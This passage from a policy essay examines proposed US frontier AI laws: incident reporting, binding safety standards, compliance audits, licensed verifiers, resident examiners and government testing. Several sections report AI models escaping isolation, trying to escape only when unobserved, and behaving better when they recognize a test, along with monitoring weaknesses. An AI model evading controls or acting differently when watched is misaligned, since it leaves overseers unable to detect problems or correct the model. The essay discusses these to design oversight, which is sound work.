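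Confidential reports can still be valuable if officials learn from them and warn others. Aviation is the usual model. Pilots who promptly report a near miss are almost always immune from discipline, as the Canary Institute notes, so they have little reason to hide mistakes. The FRONTIER Act offers no such immunity. A developer's report could reach a state attorney general who is looking for grounds to sue, which gives the company a reason to define incidents narrowly. Congress could bar officials from using a prompt near-miss report as evidence against the company that sent it, but still let them act on what they find in other ways. Immunity would be harder to justify for an incident with victims.

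Even people who are willing to report may not recognize which events count, which is another reason to define "loss of control" precisely. In 2012, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' own reporting systems had missed 86 percent of the events that harmed patients, partly because staff misunderstood which events to report.

### Empty reports and useful secrets

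Critics such as Bullock worry that reports will become a formality without minimum standards and outside audits. The incident reporting rules need the most work, because under the bill reports must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation but wouldn't have to.

The Canary Institute also complains that the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to investigate, unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence after a plane crash. This is true for most developers, but section 5 would let the Under Secretary order a special assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident. A licensed auditor with access to the company's records and staff would carry it out. In the invented example, the Under Secretary could not order one for Alder, which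 is in the middle tier. Extending the power to every developer that reports a serious incident would fix the problem without a new investigative agency.

A reporting duty may also give companies a bad incentive. As the institute points out, a developer can reduce its number of reported escapes by making models that don't try to escape, or by training models that try only when no one is watching. Both would look like progress to an official counting reports, so officials would need another way to tell them apart, such as having outsiders test the models.

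The opposite worry is that disclosure will help attackers. A published framework could reveal how a company guards its weights, and a detailed incident report could show others how to repeat an attack. Redactions and confidential reporting deal with most of this risk. But the Under Secretary would still hold unredacted safety documents from every major American developer in one place, and foreign spies would want them. Hackers have stolen sensitive government files before. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background-check records on more than 21 million people. The bill requires the Under Secretary to limit access to incident reports and protect them from intruders, but does not specify how. Because the law would require developers to send these documents, Congress should hold the office that stores them to security standards at least as strict as those it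 expects of the companies.

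## What would a binding safety standard require?

A company can obey every disclosure rule and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer publishes an honest framework that commits it to very little, follows that framework, and releases a model that helps a customer make nerve gas. The developer has not violated a disclosure law, because it told the truth about its precautions, but it has violated a duty to be safe, because those precautions were weak.

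California's rule that large developers must follow their own frameworks falls between the two, since it enforces promises that the company wrote. METR (2025) published a template for such a framework in November, using material from a European code of practice and SB 53, but said it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

For now, developers decide which levels of risk are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a step called "risk acceptance determination", and Google DeepMind (2025) describes making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) that Anthropic had not explained how it set its danger thresholds and had called itself "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Companies can also revise their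 policies at any time. Three new versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026.

The coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September asks Congress to give this decision to the government. Congress could do so in several ways, which differ in who would judge a model and what they would need to know.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

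The FRONTIER Act would take two steps toward a safety duty. First, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. These requirements could be strict, such as a ban on releasing a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon unless the developer has put specified safeguards in place. They could also merely require each company to explain its testing in more detail.

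The bill does not settle which kind Congress wants. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law, so a developer might succeed in challenging a demanding rule. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that the minimum requirements may include particular safeguards.

The second step is to test whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Only very large frontier developers would face this test.

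The bill does not put a value on a human life, so anyone applying the test has to choose one. Suppose a model will bring $10 billion in benefits over its lifetime but might cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. At $13 million per life, close to the figure the Department of Transportation has used in recent years, the deaths would represent a loss of $1.3 trillion. The benefits and the risk are equal when

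probability = $10 billion ÷ (100,000 × $13 million) ≈ 0.77 percent.

| Estimated probability of the disaster | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $1.3 billion | Passes |
| 0.5 percent | $6.5 billion | Passes |
| 1 percent | $13 billion | Fails |
| 5 percent | $65 billion | Fails |

Two competent assessors could look at the same test results, estimate the risk at 0.5 percent and 1 percent, and reach opposite verdicts. No available evidence would show which was right. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*. By this rule, a developer would need about 390 comparable releases without a disaster to show that the risk was below 0.77 percent. No developer has anything close to that record, and the safety of older models is weak evidence about more capable ones.

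The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a drug, but it has trials in which doctors record what happens to hundreds or thousands of patients. Frontier developers can test what a model can do. If the model fails at every step of making a weapon, an assessor can reasonably put the risk near zero, and the exact number won't matter. Once a model succeeds, the probability of a disaster also depends on how many people will try to misuse it and how well the safeguards will hold, so the test gives little guidance in these harder cases.

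The benefits are also uncertain, because the bill does not specify whether an assessor should compare a new model with no model at all or with the one already on sale. If the new model would add only $1 billion to its predecessor's benefits, the break-even probability falls to 0.077 percent, or about 1 in 1,300. Developers would naturally prefer the comparison with no model, since it makes the benefits look larger.

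The test also has a flaw that better measurement would not fix. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk in the example is 0.5 percent and that a $10 million safeguard would cut it in half. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $3.25 billion, but the developer could skip it and still pass the test, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

Licensed IVOs would apply the test. To get a license, each IVO would have to propose its own measures and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a license if technological change made the methods obsolete. This would let the standard keep up with the technology without a new act of Congress, but two IVOs could treat the same model differently unless the Under Secretary required common assumptions.

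The July text defines an acceptable level of risk for very large developers but only partly requires them to meet it. Failing to meet it would not in itself lead to a fine. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not responding to its report. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. Otherwise, the developer would mainly face bad publicity when it published the IVO's findings.

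### A duty of care

The Senate negotiators considered a more traditional legal duty. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on talks among Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block some models. The report relied on Senate aides and others close to the talks, and the negotiators had not published a text.

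In ordinary negligence law, a duty of care requires reasonable precautions. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

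Under this rule, the developer in the example would have to buy the $10 million safeguard, even if the estimate of risk were much too high. If the true probability of disaster were 0.005 percent, a hundredth of the original estimate, the safeguard would still prevent an expected loss of $32.5 million. A court could therefore require cheap precautions against very large harms without a precise probability, which is a major advantage over the FRONTIER Act's test.

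Whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile can depend on small differences in the estimated risk. Suppose delaying the model for a year would cost $5 billion and halve the risk. The delay would be worth its cost if the original risk were 1 percent, but not if it were 0.5 percent.

A duty of care can become stricter without new legislation. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Tugboat companies had not generally adopted such radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could not defend itself simply by showing that its competitors had failed to take the same precaution.

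But courts usually apply negligence law after someone has been hurt. If a model killed 100,000 people, damages at the value used above would come to $1.3 trillion, more than almost any company could pay. A developer that would go bankrupt long before paying in full has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. An agency able to enforce the duty before a disaster would reduce this problem, but the reported terms leave open who would enforce it and whether victims could sue. A developer could also satisfy the reported duty to design a model "with the goal of" preventing catastrophe through good intentions alone. Requiring reasonable precautions would prevent this.

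The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The bill covers many systems that could never cause a catastrophe, including chatbots that encourage suicide. Courts have had to decide for themselves whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to pursue product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death.

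On October 7, 2026, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Cantwell released six principles for federal AI rules the same day, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

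Product liability and the Senate's duty of care could work together. Lawsuits would compensate people for common injuries and penalize developers that ignored known defects, while the duty of care would address disasters too large for any company to pay for. Both would require someone to decide what a reasonable frontier developer does, and the profession has no settled standard. Each side in a trial would bring its own experts, and juries might reach inconsistent conclusions. Government standards would help, because in most states a plaintiff can use the violation of a safety regulation to prove negligence.

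### Government hazard levels

A November 2026 proposal would have the government write those standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no author or issuing office, says AI has "no common measuring stick". It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

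The proposal borrows from two existing systems. The Energy Department classifies its nuclear facilities mainly by how much of each radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from an accident could spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories.

| Biosafety level | Example of what a lab might study | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
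| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and ordinary lab benches |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Enclosed cabinets for all work with the bacteria, and airflow that draws air into the lab |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated area |

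Experts have already decided which precautions a lab needs to handle Ebola, so a lab manager doesn't have to weigh the chance of an outbreak against the value of the research, and an inspector can check whether the precautions are in place. AI safety levels could work the same way. A model that could complete a realistic attack on a corporate network, for example, might be assigned to a level that required strong protection of its weights, identity checks for certain users and constant monitoring. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but they would do it once, in public, when they wrote the levels, instead of leaving each assessor to do it privately for each model.

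To limit misuse, agencies could require safeguards that companies already use. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes five: filtering dangerous material out of training data, further training to make a model safer, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before release. A regulation could require more of these as the hazard increased. But checking that a company uses a safeguard is much easier than showing that the safeguard will stop a determined attacker.

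A standard for loss of control is harder to write. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack got around controls intended to isolate them. A rule requiring isolation would therefore have to specify how strong the isolation must be, but researchers do not yet know what would reliably contain much more capable agents.

AI models are also harder to classify than pathogens. Tuberculosis bacteria have much the same properties in every lab, but a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools, trains it further or lets it work on a problem for longer. Agencies would have to reclassify models after major changes and allow a margin of safety for abilities that tests had missed. Biosafety rules aim to keep a pathogen inside a building, whereas AI developers want to sell their models to millions of people, so their safeguards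 have to work while the public is using the product.

These differences weaken the analogy, but hazard levels still seem more workable than the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits and risks. An assessor would need to find out what a model can do, which is easier to test for hacking than for loss of control, and whether the required safeguards are in place. Both tasks are difficult, but neither requires knowing the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

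The six-month deadline is ambitious. NIST and its partners could probably use existing tests to publish initial levels for hacking in that time, and mark the levels for loss of control as provisional. The proposal does not set a schedule for revising the levels or name an agency to settle disagreements among the many agencies that would write them. Congress would need to add both, and could do so by requiring a review every six months and giving one official the final decision.

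The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the companies to check the safeguards. Its liability rules cover only AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented their systems could have to pay for the resulting harm. According to the document, legal protections written for makers of traditional military equipment can now shield AI companies, even for risks they should have anticipated. The liability rules would deter dishonest contractors but would not help a civilian injured by a commercial model.

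British legislators have identified the same gap. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons committee listed ten weaknesses in the United Kingdom's AI rules in November, and the first was the need to define harms and acceptable risks. The UK has this gap despite having one of the world's most experienced government testing bodies, so building expertise does not by itself produce a standard.

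### What the industry proposes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all asked for some binding rules. In June 2026 Anthropic published a plan that, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would extend to "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares the plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under OpenAI's proposal from the same month, the evaluator could not block a release.

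In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", the June plan.

The draft's safety standard is narrow. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This list, as Politico described it, omits chemical weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes in its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would not cover the nerve gas in the example at the start of this section. The word "imminent"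 could also exclude serious dangers. If a model taught novices to make a pathogen but no one was known to be planning an attack, the developer could argue that the risk was not imminent.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft bill under which independent evaluators would assess developers but could certify their own qualifications. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

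Anthropic has a good reason to want a judge involved, because officials restricted its Fable 5 model in June without a hearing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, less sympathetically, argued that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Both explanations may be partly right. A court can protect a company from a vindictive official, but a judge with no technical staff is poorly equipped to decide alone whether a new model is too dangerous.

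A more serious weakness is that the draft would never let the Commerce Department define what counts as a safe model or set standards for evaluators. Congress would have to pass another law to change the standard, and the draft would displace state laws on frontier AI in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" and expresses more confidence in some proposals than in others. That uncertainty is a reason to let officials revise the rules as they learn.

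Hashim also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. But Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He also suggested future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

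OpenAI's October proposal would have governments adopt safeguards on which there is already consensus and strengthen them as models improve. It would require developers, the companies that host models and even users to secure the systems they control. Governments could write such rules quickly because companies would already be following many of them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that by June 2026 the stricter state bills had stalled while modest ones reflecting industry practice had become law. But a standard limited to what companies agree on will rarely force the least careful company to do something expensive.

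Microsoft would give the government more control. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for governments to set safety and robustness standards. Officials would build on industry practice but keep authority over the requirements. This is close to the hazard-level proposal, and it is notable because Microsoft backed the 2025 moratorium.

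Microsoft also wants a debate about whether to ban the most dangerous AI capabilities. With a ban on a specific capability, no one would have to weigh its benefits against its risks for each model. But lawmakers would have to describe the capability precisely, and many dangerous capabilities are also useful. For example, a ban on models that find software flaws would also take them away from defenders. A ban on releasing models that can copy themselves to outside servers and resist shutdown would do less harm, because few customers need a model that does either.

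## Who should check developers' safety work?

A safety standard is of little use unless someone checks whether developers meet it. Outside reviewers can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough.

A framework might commit a company to testing every new model for biological weapons risk with a 20-question quiz. If staff gave the quiz each time and acted on the scores, an auditor would report that the company complied. A biologist might object that a model can fail the quiz and still guide a novice through growing a pathogen.

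Checking compliance is easier and still worthwhile. The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of releasing three models without the risk tiers it promised in its framework. An auditor with access to the company's files could probably determine within days whether the accusation is true.

The FRONTIER Act gives the two jobs to different reviewers.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
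| Main question | Did the developer substantially follow its framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Reviewer | Any competent third party with no financial ties to the developer | An organization with a federal license |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |

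### The annual compliance audit

Under the bill, a compliance auditor needs no license but must have, or hire, people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Illinois will require a similar audit from 2028.

The developer has to give the auditor timely access to records, staff and systems, but it may forbid note-taking and copying, or require auditors to read documents on its premises. These limits protect trade secrets, though an auditor who cannot take away a test log will struggle to have a specialist recheck it.

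The auditor then reports any material departures from the framework and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The bill is unclear about which version officials would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the U.S. attorney general only the redacted report, while the general rule on redactions requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Congress should give both officials the full report.

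### Licensed verifiers

An organization applying for an IVO license would have to propose its own test methods, explain how it would prescribe fixes and check that developers made them, and describe its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would also have to determine that the organization is independent of the AI industry.

Supporters like this system's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, expects competition to push IVOs to improve their methods and the threat of losing their licenses to keep them honest.

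The system could take years to start. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take a new client. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by June 30. If the first such license came on January 1, 2028, developers would have until January 1, 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until July 2029. If no applicant ever qualified, developers would never have to hire one. Congress could close this gap by having CAISI do the assessments until there are enough IVOs.

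An IVO would get better access than a compliance auditor. The developer could impose only security rules "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. The assessment would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

If an IVO delivered a report on March 1, the developer would have to describe its planned fixes by March 15. The IVO would then have seven days, until March 22 at the latest, to give its opinion of those fixes. By March 31 the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion and publish a redacted version of the original report. If new information later invalidated a favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report.

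The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or departed from its plan in a way that impaired its work. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find.

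Other provisions weaken that incentive. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly mislead anyone in a report, but section 5 sets no fine for doing so. The bill also makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO carelessly approved a model that then did $2 billion of damage to a power company's equipment, the company could not sue the IVO.

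Without some protection from lawsuits, perhaps no one would apply for a license, because a small testing organization could not insure itself against a catastrophe. But Congress could cap damages at, say, ten times the organization's annual fees and still let victims sue over gross negligence.

### When the client chooses the auditor

Auditors who depend on a client's fees have a reason not to upset the client. The problem could be severe for IVOs because they would have few potential clients. Perhaps seven companies would fall in the top tier, so an IVO that worked for two of them might lose half its revenue if one failed its audit and left.

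The best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the government required many factories to hire private pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did.

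For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

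Credit ratings show a similar pattern. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

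Being paid by the client does not always corrupt an audit. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed American companies and found that auditors who earned large consulting fees from a client were no less likely to warn that the client might fail. They thought auditors' fear of being sued and losing their reputation outweighed the fees. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove the fear of lawsuits.

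Congress faced this problem after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from the company in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but barred auditors from selling most consulting services to audit clients. It also required audit firms to change the partner in charge every five years and created a board to inspect auditors' work. The FRONTIER Act leaves most such rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. It would let the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether IVOs are independent.

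### Assigned evaluators

Trahan proposed in her November revision that the government assign evaluators to developers. Targeted News Service reported that she issued a section-by-section summary on November 19, with the full text to follow.

Assignment would also make competition work better. When developers choose, an IVO can win business by being lenient, which works against Fathom's purposes. An official assigning IVOs could give more work to those whose findings held up when someone repeated their tests. But the official could also send the harshest IVO to a company that had annoyed the White House. Random assignment among qualified IVOs would prevent this, though it would help little if only two qualified.

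### Federal examiners inside companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned November proposal for government hazard levels, would station teams of federal examiners at the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model was being built. They would address only national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

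The proposal compares them to the federal examiners at large banks and nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at each operating plant to walk the site, read its records and watch repairs. An examiner who saw OpenAI's agents reaching the internet without permission would not have had to wait for the company to report it.

Resident examiners can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades even though dozens of bank examiners worked at its offices. Examiners can also grow too close to the people they watch, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector stays at one plant. AI companies could tempt examiners with much higher salaries, so Congress would need to restrict examiners from taking jobs at companies they had recently inspected.

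The cost is manageable because there are few companies. Placing ten examiners at each of seven companies would cost $35 million a year, assuming $500,000 per examiner, including support staff. That is about a third of the annual budget that the June draft gave CAISI. Finding 70 people with the right skills would be harder than finding the money.

ARI (2026) proposes starting with government examiners and adding accredited private verifiers only once the verification market is strong enough to resist capture by the industry. This makes more sense than the FRONTIER Act's approach, which relies on a private verification market that does not yet exist.

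### Direct government testing

Government staff could also test the models themselves. In a scenario ARI wrote to illustrate its plan, a fictional company called Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory, who are separate from the examiners stationed at Unicorn, then test the model. Each specialist tests for the same kind of danger at every company, so they can compare models from different companies, which no single developer can do.

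The government has information about weapons and foreign hackers that private testers cannot legally see. Senator Cantwell also looks to a federal role in testing in her October principles (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). But Trump's June order expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026).

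OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, would require CAISI testing of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not stop a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without its results. The developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year.

Safety checks work best when they combine tests, which measure a model at one moment, with examiners, who can watch how a company behaves over months. A test can show that a model is good at hacking, but it takes an examiner inside the company to find out whether staff ignore alarms.

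### Do the methods exist?

On June 18 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published Fatima Faisal Khan's detailed critique of OpenAI's blueprint. Khan found that the blueprint's main duties depend on things that do not yet exist, including agreed ways to evaluate severe risks and a pool of qualified auditors. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop many of these later with AI companies.

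Khan's argument is strongest for two of the dangers the blueprint emphasizes, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Neither has an accepted measure, and OpenAI itself writes that policymakers lack reliable ways to track progress toward self-improvement. Whoever designs the measures will largely decide what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that companies have to contribute, since they employ most of the experts, but wants CAISI to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them.

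She also objects to the deadline. CAISI would be most likely to miss it when overloaded with new models, so companies would face the least scrutiny at those times. A short extension would be a safer default than automatic permission.

Khan questions the need for private auditors too. Governments usually license them when officials have too much work to do themselves, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government assessors could start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies and could use classified information. She accepts that a mixed system might make sense as the number of models grows.

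The critique is less convincing for hacking, where experts have useful methods but haven't agreed on a standard one. The UK institute's simulated attack clearly separated Mythos from earlier models. Reviewers can also judge a framework before they have perfect tests. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Such scoring can show that a company has set no limit on acceptable risk, though not whether its staff would respect one. Congress could therefore require assessments of frameworks and models' hacking ability immediately, and phase in the other assessments.

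Waiting would not necessarily make measurement easier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Cost is one likely reason. METR often describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. For a test with 50 tasks of 40 hours each, paying three people $100 an hour to do every task would cost $600,000 for the human comparison alone. If the tasks took 400 hours, it would cost $6 million, and each person would need ten weeks of full-time work per task. Developers might release a better model before the testers finished.

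### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic illustrates how much a reviewer's access matters. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out eight claims to support its conclusion that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They included claims that the models probably could not do serious harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

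METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed it.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reasoning is worrying for later models, because limited ability will no longer prevent harm as models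 improve.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong reason to give reviewers unredacted documents and let an official challenge redactions.

On October 15 Anthropic announced much deeper access for six METR staff, who received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. The arrangement weakens the objection that embedded examiners would be an intolerable security risk, since a leading developer has now accepted something similar.

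On November 5, METR published the results, which concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for this danger. An auditor could not settle that question just by checking whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, because it depends on a technical judgment about what the models can do. Compliance and adequacy are therefore harder to separate in practice than in the FRONTIER Act.

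Anthropic kept the right to redact nonpublic information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the redactions, but the public has to trust METR on much of the argument. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could see an IVO's full report and supporting evidence, so at least one official could check the IVO's reasoning.

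### Models that recognize tests

Even a reviewer with full access may get misleading results if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

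Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models behave differently when they recognize a test. The researchers altered models' written reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were more aware, and more when they were less aware. A good score may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in ordinary use. Those models are now more than a year old, but the problem remains. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

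Reviewers can respond by making tests more realistic, though this gets harder as models get better at spotting tests. They can also look inside the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing a test, and some kinds of misbehavior became more common. Outsiders can do this only if the developer lets them work with the model's weights or runs the experiment for them. The FRONTIER Act would entitle an IVO to access "systems" but does not mention weights, so the Under Secretary should make clear that this access covers such experiments.

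Reviewers could also get around the problem by examining records of real work, since no one would have to invent a convincing test. A reviewer could read a sample of what a model did over several months of writing code for its developer and look for attempts to get around controls. This works only if the developer keeps complete records and its monitoring catches the episodes worth reading. Reviewers should therefore plant fake incidents in the records to measure how many the monitoring misses.

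## Should the government be able to stop a model?

An examiner's finding that a model is dangerous has little effect unless someone has the power to act on it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two AI models off the market using powers that Congress had created for other purposes.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 refused most hacking work and was open to the public. Mythos 5 refused less, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations to use in defending computer systems.

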